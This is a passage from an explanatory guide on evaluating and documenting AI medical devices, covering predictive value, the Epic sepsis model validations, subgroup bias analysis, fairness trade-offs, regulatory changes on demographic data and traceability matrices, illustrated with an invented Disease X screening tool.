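At a prevalence of 5%, the positive predictive value is (0.84 × 0.05) / (0.84 × 0.05 + 0.17 × 0.95) = 0.042 / 0.2035, or about 21%. The table shows the expected results for 10,000 patients at three prevalence rates.

| Prevalence | Sick patients found | Sick patients missed | False alarms | Positive predictive value |
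|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1,680 | 320 | 1,360 | 55% |
| 5% | 420 | 80 | 1,615 | 21% |
| 2% | 168 | 32 | 1,666 | 9% |

As prevalence falls, the same software, with the same parameters and threshold, goes from fewer than one false alarm per sick patient found to almost ten. Its predictive value is below the study's goal of 50% when prevalence is below about 17%, so a manufacturer could pass or fail this endpoint through its choice of hospitals. Within the study, the predictive value at one of the five sites was only 51.4%, and a study of that site alone would probably have missed the goal.

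A better goal would have been specificity, or positive predictive value at a stated prevalence that matches the intended use. To reach a positive predictive value of 50% at a prevalence of 2%, the software would need a specificity of about 98% instead of 83%.

The formula is only a starting point, because sensitivity and specificity can also change with the patients. In an ordinary clinic, people with the disease may have milder cases that are harder to detect, and people without it may have fewer other heart problems that cause false positives.

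A low predictive value is not always a reason to reject a device. A heart ultrasound is painless, and many clinics would accept several unnecessary ones to find one sick patient. Decision curve analysis, which the FDA lists among its suggested methods, puts this trade-off into numbers:

net benefit = true positives − (false positives × harm of a false alarm relative to the benefit of finding a case)

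Suppose a clinic would accept nine unnecessary scans to find one sick patient, so each false alarm counts as one-ninth of a case found. At 20% prevalence, the software's net benefit per 10,000 patients is 1,680 − 1,360/9, or about 1,529, compared with 1,111 for scanning everybody. At 2%, it is 168 − 1,666/9, or about −17, so the clinic would do slightly better to scan nobody. A higher threshold might fix this, but the software would then miss more cases. The analysis is particularly relevant to Disease X because places where imaging is scarce have the fewest scans to spare.

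### AUC, calibration and repeatability

Sensitivity and specificity describe a single threshold. The area under the curve (AUC) summarises all of them. The curve plots sensitivity against the false alarm rate (1 − specificity) as the threshold moves, and the area underneath has a simple meaning:

AUC = the chance that a random sick patient scores higher than a random healthy one, with ties counting as half

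Suppose two sick patients score 0.9 and 0.4, and three healthy ones score 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1. Pairing each sick patient with each healthy one gives six pairs. The sick patient scores higher in five of them, so the AUC is 5/6, or 0.83.

The AUC is useful for comparing models, but it summarizes performance across all thresholds, and no clinic uses them all at once. *Transforming sepsis management*, a 2025 review, says that hospitals also need the sensitivity and positive predictive value at the threshold that will trigger alerts. The AUC also does not depend on how common the disease is, so it would be the same in every row of the table above.

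It says nothing about calibration either. If a developer halved every score, the AUC would not change, but a patient with a 40% risk would now appear to have a 20% risk. One way to measure calibration is to sort patients into groups with similar scores and average the gaps:

calibration error = sum over groups of (share of patients in the group × |average predicted risk − observed rate|)

A device can do well on all of these measures and still give the same patient two different results. A precision study checks for this by repeating the measurement with the same operator and machine (repeatability) and with different ones (reproducibility). With the invented Disease X threshold of 0.21, a patient whose two traces, taken minutes apart, score 0.20 and 0.22 would get opposite results. The FDA says these studies are fairly inexpensive because they need no reference standard, but they are unsuitable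 for some devices, such as those that expose patients to radiation.

### Testing the model, the clinician and the outcome

The Disease X study tested the software without clinicians, comparing its answers with the ultrasound results. This supports the claim that the software detects 84% of cases in patients like those in the study, but not the claim that doctors detect more disease when they use it.

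For the second claim, manufacturers run reader studies, in which clinicians assess the same cases with and without the device. In a typical design, perhaps 15 doctors would each judge 200 patients twice, several weeks apart so that they forget the cases. The FDA says reader studies usually provide the main evidence for imaging devices that help clinicians make decisions. The more a device acts on its own, the more important tests of the model alone become.

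Doctors can reduce a model's benefit by ignoring correct warnings or trusting wrong ones. If they ordered an ultrasound after only three-quarters of the Disease X software's correct warnings, the share of sick patients who get a scan because of it would fall from 84% to 63%. One weakness of reader studies is that doctors who know they are being tested may pay more attention than they would at the end of a night shift.

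Neither kind of study shows that patients live longer or feel better. Showing this requires an outcome study, ideally a randomised trial in which some clinics or patients get the device and others do not.

| Study | Comparison | Claim it can support for Disease X |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | Software's answer against ultrasound | The software finds 84% of cases |
| Reader study | Doctors with the software against doctors without it | Doctors choose the right patients for a scan more often |
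| Outcome study | Patients whose clinics use the software against patients whose clinics do not | Patients have fewer heart problems |

Requiring an outcome trial for every screening aid would be unreasonable, because trials can take years and the software may have changed by the end. But a manufacturer without one should not advertise that its product improves health. The Disease X model card meets this standard because it lists "point-of-care screening" as the benefit and contains no claim that patients will live longer.

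### The Epic sepsis model

External validation tests a model on patients from sites that supplied no training data. The best-known example of why it matters is a model from Epic Systems, which makes electronic record software for hospitals. The model predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and warns staff when a patient's score is high. Epic developed and validated it on 405,000 patient encounters, according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, and hundreds of American hospitals adopted it.

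In 2021, *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* tested Epic's sepsis prediction model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan and found an AUC of 0.63, substantially worse than Epic had reported. According to *Physiological Data Integration and Predictive Modeling in Intensive Care*, the model caught 33% of sepsis cases at the alert threshold, and only 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis, or about seven false alarms for every correct one.

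Part of the gap arose because Epic and the Michigan researchers defined sepsis differently. Epic used billing codes, which the researchers considered imprecise and not clinically meaningful. One of them nevertheless said that Epic's analysis was not wrong, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. The model also used antibiotic orders as an input, and a doctor who orders antibiotics probably already suspects an infection.

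The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reported that the model also did worse at hospitals with more sepsis cases, more cancer patients and more people with several illnesses. Across several external validations, the model's AUC ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83.

Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022, using a different type of model that hospitals can retrain on their own patients. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) evaluated it in 227,091 hospital encounters across four health systems. It performed better than the first version at every site, and its AUC of 0.82 to 0.92 was in line with Epic's own figures of 0.83 to 0.86. The table gives results at the score threshold that identified 60% of the sepsis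 cases in the analysis.

| Health system | AUC | Score needed | Sepsis rate | Positive predictive value | Sepsis cases left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 4.1% | 13% | 30.1% |
| Oregon | 0.85 | 29 | 6.4% | 26% | 15.4% |
| Emory | 0.90 | 37 | 3.5% | 25% | 9.8% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 1.8% | 20% | 20.0% |

MetroHealth has the best AUC, but its predictive value is lower than Oregon's because sepsis is much rarer at MetroHealth. The last column shows cases that the study excluded because sepsis began within the first hour, before a blood count was available. Epic advises against relying on scores from that period. If those patients count as missed, Michigan's sensitivity falls from 60% to about 42%.

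All four health systems had first tuned the model on their own past patients, so this was not strictly an external validation. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) tested the general version at three hospitals near Boston without retraining it. The AUC was 0.86 when each hospital stay counted once and 0.62 when each prediction counted separately. The number of false alerts per correct one rose from 6 to 24.

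The model produces a new score every 15 minutes, so the test result depends heavily on how researchers count the scores. In the first method, the researchers took the highest score in the eight hours before sepsis began for patients who developed it, and the highest score of the whole stay for everyone else. Patients without sepsis had little time to trigger a false alarm because they typically stayed for under five hours, compared with almost seven days for patients with sepsis. When the team also simulated muting repeat alerts for eight hours, as many hospitals do, the AUC fell to 0.53. Wong and colleagues found a smaller drop when they counted individual predictions, perhaps because their sites had retrained the model.

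The definition of sepsis also affects the results. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, compared one set of predictions from 198,494 encounters with three standard definitions. The AUC was 0.85, 0.89 or 0.94, depending on the definition. The definition with the highest AUC was not the one under which alerts were most often correct, so which result is "best" depends on the measure. When the team kept only predictions made before a doctor first ordered a lactate test, a common step when sepsis is suspected, the AUC under one definition fell from 0.89 to 0.75.

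The calibration error under that definition was 0.05, or 5 percentage points. Only 2.9% of these patients had sepsis, so the average error was larger than the average risk. Epic's score is not meant as a percentage, and with an error this large it should not be read as one.

A manufacturer could pick the most flattering combination of definition, counting method and exclusions after seeing the data and still report only true numbers. The plan therefore has to set all three in advance. The second version of Epic's sepsis model is clearly better than the first, but none of these studies shows that it saves lives. In August 2025, four years after the Michigan study, more than 100 healthcare organisations were still using the first version. Wong and colleagues add that better results have been reported for some other sepsis models, including Sepsis Watch, which researchers tested in an external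 validation at several sites in 2025.

### Devices that generate text

A device that writes advice cannot be scored with a four-cell table, because two different answers may both be good and a fluent answer may contain a dangerous sentence. In August 2026 the FDA acknowledged that its usual approach, extensive testing on a representative sample of inputs and outputs, may be impractical for such devices. *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) describes the alternative the agency is considering, which borrows from how doctors qualify. The finished device would first undergo a set of benchmark tests, and a clinical study would then confirm its performance.

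Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) explains that the amount of evidence would depend on how independently the device acts and how much harm a wrong answer could do. These are still ideas, but Taylor reports that drafting guidance on generative AI is among the FDA's priorities for fiscal 2027.

Exam scores are a limited way to compare a language model with doctors. A medical exam tests a small part of what a doctor needs to know, on the assumption that someone who passes can handle the rest. Nobody has established that this assumption holds for language models, which may also have seen published exam questions during training. Much of the evidence would therefore have to come from the clinical study.

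Manufacturers can still set criteria in advance. The language model in the earlier example reads a patient's notes and drafts advice on whether to order an echocardiogram. Its manufacturer could assemble 500 unpublished cases and have cardiologists write down what each answer must mention and what would make it dangerous. Other cardiologists would then grade the answers without knowing whether a doctor or the software wrote them. The plan would set separate limits for dangerous answers and merely incomplete ones, because an average grade could hide a few dangerous answers.

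If a test finds no dangerous answers in n cases, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n, with 95% confidence. For a test of 500 cases, that is 0.6%, or up to 600 dangerous answers a year if clinics use the software 100,000 times a year.

The plan should also specify how many times the software will be run on each case, because its answers to the same case vary. If each answer has a 98% chance of being acceptable and the runs are independent, the chance that five in a row are acceptable is only about 90%. A company that counted only the best of five answers would report a much higher figure for the same software.

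### Reporting guidelines

Researchers have agreed on checklists of what a published study should report, and the right one depends on the type of study:

- TRIPOD+AI (2024) is for studies that develop or test a prediction model, such as the Disease X study.
- TRIPOD-LLM (2025) adapts it for studies of large language models in healthcare.
- DECIDE-AI (2022) is for small, early studies of decision support in real clinics, where the main questions are safety and how people use the system.
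- CONSORT-AI (2020) is for randomised trials of treatments or other interventions that involve AI. A companion, SPIRIT-AI, covers the protocols for such trials.

The FDA's draft points manufacturers to the last three, though it does not require them to follow any.

The checklists make weaknesses easier to see, but they do not specify which endpoints or threshold to use. Wong et al. and Dutta et al. both followed TRIPOD+AI when they studied the same Epic model. One team reported its main results at 60% sensitivity and the other used several thresholds, so a hospital still cannot compare their false alarm rates directly.

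## Recording known biases and limitations

The Disease X software finds 84% of sick patients on average, but it may miss more of them in some groups. The technical file should record which patients, machines and clinics the software works less well for, how large the difference is, and how the manufacturer knows.

The FDA defines AI bias as a tendency to produce incorrect results in a systematic but sometimes unforeseeable way, because of limits in the training data or wrong assumptions during training. Bias repeatedly affects the same kinds of patients, whereas random errors can affect anyone. Limitations are broader and include anything the device does poorly and anything nobody has tested, such as how the Disease X software reads traces from patients with pacemakers.

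### Where bias comes from

A file should cover at least four sources of bias: patients missing from the data, labels that measure the wrong thing, shortcuts learned by the model, and use outside the intended setting. Each needs its own check, because a subgroup analysis will miss some of them.

Underrepresenting a group of patients in training data can make a model less accurate for that group. Larrazabal, Nieto and colleagues (2020), in *Gender imbalance in medical imaging datasets produces biased classifiers for computer-aided diagnosis*, trained networks on sets of chest X-rays in which women made up 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the patients. They then tested each network on men and women separately. The networks did worse on whichever sex was scarce in training, even when that sex made up a quarter of the patients.

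Bias can also be worse for people who belong to more than one affected group. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*, tested models that learn from X-rays and text together on five datasets from around the world. Compared with radiologists, the models more often missed disease in groups such as women and Black patients, and the rates were higher still for Black women. A technical file that reported results for sex and race only in separate tables would not show this higher rate.

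Wrong labels are harder to spot. The best-known case is the healthcare-cost algorithm from the section on data. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined its scores for 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital. At the score that automatically put patients into an extra-care programme, Black patients had 26.3% more chronic illnesses than white patients. Removing the disparity would have raised the share of Black patients of those selected from 17.7% to 46.5%. The algorithm did not use race as an input, and it predicted costs about equally well for both groups, so a developer who tested it against its cost labels would have found nothing wrong.

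The Disease X label could have a similar flaw. Women's hearts are smaller on average, so a 14-millimetre wall may be more abnormal in a small woman than a 15-millimetre wall in a large man. If so, the reference standard counts some sick women as healthy. The test results for women would still look fine because the test uses the same standard.

Inputs can be biased as well as labels. *Racial Bias in Pulse Oximetry Measurement* (Sjoding et al., 2020) compared fingertip sensor estimates of blood oxygen with laboratory tests of the same patients' blood. In one group of hospital patients, 11.7% of Black patients and 3.6% of white patients whose sensor readings looked acceptable had dangerously low oxygen. A model that uses these readings as input can inherit the error. The FDA listed guidance on the evidence for these sensors as "under construction" for fiscal 2026.

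Shortcuts are patterns that predict the label in the training data but are unrelated to the disease. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia in chest radiographs*, used 158,323 X-rays from three American sources. At one source 34.2% of the X-rays showed pneumonia, and at another only 1.2% did. A network could identify which of these two an X-ray came from more than 99.9% of the time. A pneumonia model trained on both had an AUC of 0.93 on new patients from the same two sources but 0.82 on patients from the third. Ranking the new patients from the first two sources only by where their X-ray was taken would have given an AUC of 0.86.

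A developer can check for this kind of shortcut by measuring performance separately for each machine. If the Disease X network treated one make of ECG machine as a sign of disease, it would raise false alarms for most healthy patients recorded on that make. The published figures show no such pattern. Sensitivity ranges from 83.6% to 85.4% across the four machines, and positive predictive value from 54.3% to 57.9%.

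A device that performs well in its maker's tests can also perform poorly elsewhere. *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics for the Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy* (Beede et al., 2020) followed Google's eye-screening software in 11 clinics in Thailand. The software had been highly accurate in the laboratory, but in the first six months it rejected 393 of 1,838 photographs (21%) as too poor to grade, partly because nurses took them in rooms they could not darken properly.

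An alert threshold that works at one hospital does not always work at another. If Michigan had copied Emory's much higher threshold for Epic's updated sepsis model, it would have missed many more patients.

### What the Disease X subgroup results can show

Subgroup analysis means reporting performance separately for groups of patients, sites or machines. The FDA's draft says the plan should generally cover sex, age, race, ethnicity, disease variables, hospital and equipment. The draft's own example reports sensitivity and positive predictive value by race, age, machine and hospital, but not by ethnicity or sex, although half the patients are women. It also omits specificity, so a reader cannot directly compare how often healthy people in each group get a false alarm.

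The agency left placeholders where the confidence intervals should be, because it could not calculate them for invented data. They can be estimated by assuming that 20% of every group has the disease. American Indian and Alaska Native patients make up 1.3% of the study, which is 325 people, of whom about 65 would be sick. The software found 81.6% of them. The formula from the previous section gives

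81.6% ± 1.96 × √(0.816 × 0.184 / 65) = 81.6% ± 9.4 points

or about 72% to 91%. The study's goal was a lower limit of at least 75%, so the results cannot show that the software meets the goal for this group.

| Group | Estimated sick patients | Reported sensitivity | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 3,775 | 85.3% | 84% to 86% |
| Black or African American | 680 | 82.9% | 80% to 86% |
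| Asian | 315 | 83.9% | 80% to 88% |
| Two or more races | 150 | 84.1% | 78% to 90% |
| American Indian and Alaska Native | 65 | 81.6% | 72% to 91% |
| Native Hawaiian and Pacific Islander | 15 | 83.6% | 59% to 95% |

(The last row uses the Wilson method, because the simple formula gives an upper limit above 100% for so few patients.)

How many patients would settle the matter? If the true sensitivity for American Indian and Alaska Native patients is 81.6%, the number of sick patients needed for a 90% chance of meeting the goal is

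n = (1.96 + 1.28)² × 0.816 × 0.184 / (0.816 − 0.75)² ≈ 360

At a disease rate of 20%, a study would need about 1,800 American Indian and Alaska Native people. Recruiting that many without changing their share of the sample would take almost 140,000 patients in total. Adding about 1,500 patients from hospitals that serve many American Indian and Alaska Native people would cost far less.

It would take even more patients to find out whether the software works less well for the smaller group than for white patients. The reported gap is 3.7 points, with a margin of error of about 9.5 points, so the software could work better for the smaller group. To have a 90% chance of detecting a true gap of 3.7 points, the study would need about 1,550 sick patients from that group, or more than 7,700 people in all.

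The FDA does not expect this for every group. If a manufacturer makes a specific claim about a subgroup, the study should include enough of those patients to support it. Otherwise, the manufacturer should try to include reasonable numbers so that the results have some meaning. This seems a fair compromise if the file gives the intervals. Without them, readers may take 81.6% for a small shortfall when the true shortfall could be large or zero.

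When a developer tests many groups, some differences will look real by chance. For the example's 21 subgroups, the chance of at least one false "significant" difference would be 66% if the comparisons were independent. Subgroups overlap, so that figure is only a guide. A developer who finds one bad result among 21 should usually collect more data on that group before announcing a bias or dismissing the result. Combining characteristics soon leaves too few patients to analyse. The example study would contain about 31 American Indian and Alaska Native women aged 80 or over, and perhaps six of them would be sick.

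A larger sample cannot correct for how the patients were selected. If doctors send American Indian patients for an ultrasound only when they are very ill, the study measures how well the software detects advanced disease in them. Adding more such patients would make that estimate more precise, but would not show how well the software detects earlier disease.

Reviewers should also check the arithmetic. The sensitivities by race, weighted by share of the sample, average 84.8%, but the sensitivity for the whole study is 84.0%. Different disease rates could explain this only if white patients made up about 37% of patients with the disease, compared with 75.5% of the sample. No whole number of patients out of 15 gives 83.6%, since 12 is 80% and 13 is 86.7%. These errors are harmless in a made-up example, but in a real file they would suggest that someone had calculated the subgroup figures from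 a different dataset.

### Writing a limitation that a clinician can use

A useful description of a limitation includes the group or condition affected, the size of the effect, the evidence, and what the user should do. If nobody has measured the effect, the description should list it as unknown. The table compares vague wording with precise wording invented for the Disease X software.

| Vague | Precise |
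|---|---|
| Performance may vary between racial groups. | In American Indian and Alaska Native patients, the software found 82% of cases. This is based on about 65 sick patients, and the true figure could be between 72% and 91%. After a negative result, still arrange an ultrasound if the patient has symptoms or a family history of heart disease. |
| Not evaluated in all cardiac patients. | The study excluded patients with pacemakers, so accuracy in them is unknown. Do not use the software for these patients. |
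| Predictive value depends on prevalence. | Where 2% of patients have Disease X, only about 9 in 100 positive results will be correct. This is a calculation from the study's sensitivity and specificity. Confirm every positive result with an ultrasound before starting treatment. |

The FDA's completed model card is closer to the left-hand column. The only patient group it warns about is people under 40, who were 10% of participants, so performance in them may be "not fully characterized". It gives no advice for a doctor with a 35-year-old patient. The choice of group is also odd, because the study had 2,500 patients under 40 and the reported sensitivity for them, 84.9%, was above average. The card doesn't mention the 325 American Indian and Alaska Native patients or the 75 Pacific Islanders. The warning would be justified if few of the patients under 40 had Disease X, which may be rare in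 young people, but the card doesn't give that number.

A manufacturer can also list too many limitations. A clinician will not read 40 of them before looking at a heart trace, and a long list can protect the company better than the patient. The model card should include the few that change what a user does, and the full instructions should include the rest. The FDA wants all known limitations in the labelling, including ones too minor for a formal warning. It gives the example of a training dataset with only a few patients who had a rare form of a disease. A user would want to know this when the model suggests that form as a diagnosis.

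Each limitation should also name the software version it applies to, because retraining can remove a weakness or introduce one.

### Narrowing the intended use or adding a warning

When a device performs poorly in a group of patients, the manufacturer can exclude that group from the intended use or include the group and warn users. The FDA notes that poor performance in a subgroup could make a device unsafe for those patients and so narrow the population it may be intended for.

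Excluding a group can harm its patients if the alternative is no test at all. Suppose a remote clinic without an ultrasound machine sees 1,000 American Indian patients, 200 of whom have Disease X. Even at 72% sensitivity, the bottom of the interval, the software would find 144 of them. Excluding the group because the manufacturer recruited too few of its members would mean missing those cases. But the other 56 would get a negative result, which could falsely reassure a doctor who might otherwise have referred some of them.

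Warnings also work only if someone reads them. If a hospital runs the software automatically on every trace, the doctor may see only the result. ISO 14971, the international standard for risk management, therefore puts safer design ahead of protective measures, and both ahead of information for users. Pacemakers suit a design change because the software could detect the electrical spikes that many of them leave on a trace and show an error message.

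A reasonable rule is to exclude a group when there is a specific reason to expect failure, and to warn when the only problem is a small sample. Pacemakers change the shape of the heartbeat on an ECG, so it makes sense to exclude patients who have one. Being American Indian is not known to change the trace in a comparable way, so a warning and a larger study make more sense.

Under American law, the FDA can clear a 510(k) device on the condition that its label states a limitation. It can do so if it expects people to use the device for a purpose outside the label and that use could cause harm. The FDA's "under construction" list for fiscal 2026 included a guidance called "Substantial Equivalence with Limitations."

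### When measures of fairness conflict

A device could be called fair if it finds the same share of sick patients in every group, if it raises false alarms for the same share of healthy patients, or if a positive result is equally likely to be right for everyone. These definitions conflict when the disease is more common in one group than in another. Alexandra Chouldechova, a statistician, showed why in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017), using scores that predict whether defendants will reoffend. For any test,

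false alarm rate = prevalence / (1 − prevalence) × (1 − PPV) / PPV × sensitivity

If two groups have the same sensitivity and the same positive predictive value (PPV) but different prevalence, their false alarm rates have to differ, unless the test never raises a false alarm.

Suppose 20% of one group and 10% of another have Disease X, and the software has a sensitivity of 84% and a specificity of 83% in both. A positive result is then right 55% of the time in the first group and 35% in the second. To reach 55% in the second group at the same sensitivity, the software would need a specificity of 92.4%. The developers could raise the threshold for the second group, but the software would miss more of the sick patients in that group.

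Equal sensitivity is probably the best priority for a screening aid like this one, because a missed case does more harm than an unnecessary ultrasound. False alarms would matter more for a test that leads straight to surgery. The manufacturer should record in the file which measure it chose and why, preferably in the plan written before testing began.

Correcting a gap can hurt the group that was doing better. The software found 85.3% of cases in white patients and 82.9% in Black patients. Raising the threshold for white patients until their figure fell to 82.9% would close the gap, but the software would miss about 90 more sick white patients in the study and no Black patient would be better off. *Improving the Fairness of Chest X-ray Classifiers* (Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues, 2022) found that methods which equalised performance between groups did so by making it worse for all of them.

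Lowering the threshold for Black patients would find more of their cases but cause more false alarms for them. The software would also need each patient's race, which is often missing or wrong in hospital records, and many doctors would object to using race this way.

A correction for bias may not hold at other hospitals. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, reduced the gaps between groups by removing demographic shortcuts from imaging models. The improvement held on data like the training data, but the models that were fairest on that data were often not the fairest at other hospitals. A manufacturer that reports a corrected bias should therefore show results from a site whose data was not used in the correction.

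Making an algorithm fairer does not always reduce its accuracy. Obermeyer and colleagues retrained the cost algorithm to predict a combination of health and cost, which reduced the excess illness among Black patients at a given score by 84%. Better labels and more data from neglected groups can help some patients without harming others, so developers should try them before adjusting thresholds.

### Using sensitive data to look for bias in the EU

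Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that Article 10(5) of the AI Act originally let only providers of high-risk systems use sensitive data, such as ethnicity, to test for bias. The new Article 4a extends this permission to organisations that use high-risk systems, including hospitals, and to providers and users of other AI. A hospital could therefore use its patients' ethnicity data to check whether the Disease X software misses more cases in one ethnic group than in others.

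The Commission proposed the weaker test of "necessary" processing, but Parliament and the Council both raised it to "strictly necessary", according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). A company must consider alternatives first. It can easily rule out synthetic data for a final test, but anonymised data are harder to dismiss because heart traces labelled with ethnicity but not identity might be enough.

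Orrick lists further safeguards, including pseudonymisation (replacing names with codes), access controls, limits on sharing the data, and timely deletion. Cuatrecasas adds that the data must be deleted once the bias has been corrected. The manufacturer has to keep the technical file for at least ten years, so the file may outlast the data. It can keep the totals for each group, but nobody could recheck them against individual records, and a manufacturer that retrained the model later might have to collect the data again.

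Article 4a does not require anyone to look for bias. For makers of high-risk devices, that duty comes from the AI Act's data rules, which will apply to them from August 2028. The data that Article 4a permits them to use may also be unavailable, because many European hospitals do not record ethnicity.

### American guidance on demographic data since January 2025

In the United States, the uncertainty is political. A 2022 law requires companies to send the FDA a diversity action plan before a pivotal study, the main study that supports an application. According to Crowell & Moring's *After Trump Executive Orders, FDA Removes Diversity Guidance From Website*, the plan must set enrolment goals by age group, sex, race and ethnicity, justify them, and describe how the company will meet them. The FDA published draft guidance on these plans in June 2024.

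By 24 January 2025, four days after President Trump took office, that draft had disappeared from the FDA's website, along with a draft on sex- and gender-specific data for devices. Arnold & Porter (2025) noted that the agency had not formally withdrawn either. AgencyIQ's *FDA begins restoring some documents following court order* attributes the diversity draft's removal to an executive order against diversity, equity and inclusion programmes.

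Doctors for America, an organisation of physicians and trainees, sued over the wider removal of health pages. On 11 February 2025 a judge ordered the pages restored, and the FDA began putting documents back the next day (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Doctors for America v. Office of Personnel Management*). In July Judge Bates (2025) ordered the agencies to restore the 29 January versions of pages that the plaintiffs had identified. The government did not appeal before the deadline.

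The diversity draft is therefore online again, but under a notice that reads "This page does not reflect reality". In September 2026 FDA's *Diversity Action Plans to Improve Enrollment of Participants from Underrepresented Populations* (2024) was still a draft. The law called for a final version by about June 2025, according to AgencyIQ's *FDA pulls diversity action plan guidance, other diversity programs after executive order*. The duty to submit plans covers only studies that start enrolling at least 180 days after the final guidance appears, so without that guidance it applies to no one.

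On 31 March 2025 the FDA also reissued its 2014 guidance on sex-specific data in device studies. Al-Faruque (2025), in *FDA reissues sex-specific data guidance after sanitizing anything considered DEI-related*, reports that the new version has no references to gender, mentions race only in footnotes, and omits the section explaining that the same recommendations could help with age, race and ethnicity. Eglovitch (2026), in *FDA revises guidance on studying sex differences, removing gender references*, reported in January that the agency had removed references to gender from a separate draft on sex differences in clinical trials. The revised draft still describes women as underrepresented in some areas of research.

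FDA's *Evaluation and Reporting of Age-, Race-, and Ethnicity-Specific Data* (2017), the most relevant document for a subgroup analysis, seems to be unchanged. It was still listed as final in February 2026, with no disclaimer. It recommends that device studies enrol representative proportions of the relevant groups and report results for them.

The January 2025 draft on AI devices also still recommends subgroup results by race and ethnicity. But the FDA issued it two weeks before the change of administration, and it cites several of the documents that have since been removed or rewritten, so the final version may recommend less. A manufacturer would still be unwise to stop recording race and ethnicity in the meantime, because the data may be impossible to add to a finished study if a reviewer asks for them.

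## Tracing a claim back to its evidence

A manufacturer that excludes patients with pacemakers from its study has to reflect that decision in the software's requirements, tests and warnings. Engineers track these connections in a traceability matrix, a table in which each row links a hazard, a requirement, a design choice, a data version, a model version, a test and a statement in the instructions for use. A reader can follow a row in either direction, from the hazard to the instructions or back.

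A matrix for a modest product might have 200 lines. If each of the seven entries in a line is 99% likely to be right, and errors are independent, about 14 lines will contain a mistake (200 × (1 − 0.99⁷)). So even a careful team needs someone else to check its matrix.

### What the standards add

Each line starts with ISO 14971, the risk management standard. The manufacturer lists what could go wrong, estimates how often and how badly it could hurt someone, and chooses a control. It then has to show that the control is in the product and that it works. According to Team-NB's *Best Practice Guidance for the Submission of Technical Documentation* (2026), reviewers often cannot tell which records are meant to show that a control is present and which that it works. The notified bodies also object to scales that call a harm "occasional" when it happens in one of every 10 to 100 cases. The Disease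 X software missed 800 sick patients among the 25,000 people it tested, or about 1 in 31, so its most serious error would count as "occasional" on such a scale.

IEC 62304 covers how a company develops and maintains software. It has three safety classes, A to C, based on the harm a failure could cause, and the higher classes need more documents. The company must list outside code that it did not develop under the standard, such as the PyTorch library, with each item's version and maker. It must also list the bugs it knew about at release and explain why each was acceptable, and this list is a good place to look first after an incident.

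ISO 13485 covers the quality management system, including who approves documents, how long the company keeps records, and how it handles suppliers and complaints. Without such rules, a traceability matrix could be out of date a month after someone completes it.

These standards were not designed around machine learning. Team-NB and IG-NB's *Artificial Intelligence in Medical Devices* (2024), the notified bodies' questionnaire, ties most of its questions to existing standards, such as basing version control of datasets on the ISO 13485 clause about records. But five of its eight questions on labelling data have no reference. The FDA recommends AAMI CR34971, a guide to applying ISO 14971 to machine learning, which fills some of the gaps. Manufacturers still have to work out for themselves much of what goes in the data and model columns.

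### The pacemaker line

The table shows what the pacemaker line could look like for Disease X. The identifiers, controls and tests are invented.

| Entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Hazard H-07 | A pacemaker changes the shape of the heartbeat, the software reports "Disease X not likely", and a sick patient gets no ultrasound |
| Requirement R-31 | The software gives no result for a patient with a pacemaker |
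| Design choice D-12 | The software asks the user about pacemakers and also rejects any trace that carries a pacing mark |
| Data versions | Study set 3, with no pacemaker patients; pacemaker set 1, with 300 marked traces from machines A to D |
| Model version | 1.0.1 |
| Test V-58 | All 300 pacemaker traces produce the error message, even if the user answers "no pacemaker" |
| Test U-09 | Fifteen clinicians read the warning and explain what they would do for a pacemaker patient |
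| Instructions, section 4 | "Do not use for patients with a pacemaker. Arrange an ultrasound if you suspect Disease X." |

Many ECG machines detect a pacemaker's pulses with faster electronics and attach a mark to the recording, and the software should use that mark. The software is poorly suited to finding the pulses itself, because a pulse often lasts only about half a millisecond and the software receives one number per lead every 2 milliseconds. The filter in the specimen record would also smooth away most of what remained. The software should ask the user as well, because a pacemaker that acts only when the heart slows down may produce no pulses in 10 seconds.

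If the software rejects all 300 traces, the true failure rate for marked traces could still be as high as 1%. The line needs the second test because Team-NB expects evidence that users understand any warning a manufacturer relies on to control a risk.

### When a link is missing

The model card in the FDA's own example mentions the risk of using the software in "an unsupported patient population" and lists four controls: clinical validation, software testing, human factors testing and labelling. The first three are tests, which Team-NB does not accept as controls because a test can show that a protection works but does not protect anyone. Labelling is a control, but the example includes no warning about pacemakers. Team-NB describes the same fault in files that list "IFU" (instructions for use) as the control without specifying what the manufacturer added to the instructions. The full file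 might contain a pacemaker warning, but a reviewer would have to ask.

A quick way to find such gaps is to look for each of the study's exclusions elsewhere in the file. In the Disease X example, the age limit reappears in the indications for use and the list of compatible machines in the device description. The model card also lists corrupt or missing leads as an exclusion, which the study description omits. Pacemakers are listed as an exclusion in both places but aren't mentioned anywhere else in the file.

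The consequences depend on which link is missing. If nobody wrote the requirement, a developer could remove the pacemaker check from the next version without breaking any rule. If nobody recorded the data version, the reviewer could not tell whether the 300 traces came from all four machines. If the instructions do not explain the error message, a nurse may keep recording the same patient until the device accepts a trace.

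### How reviewers work

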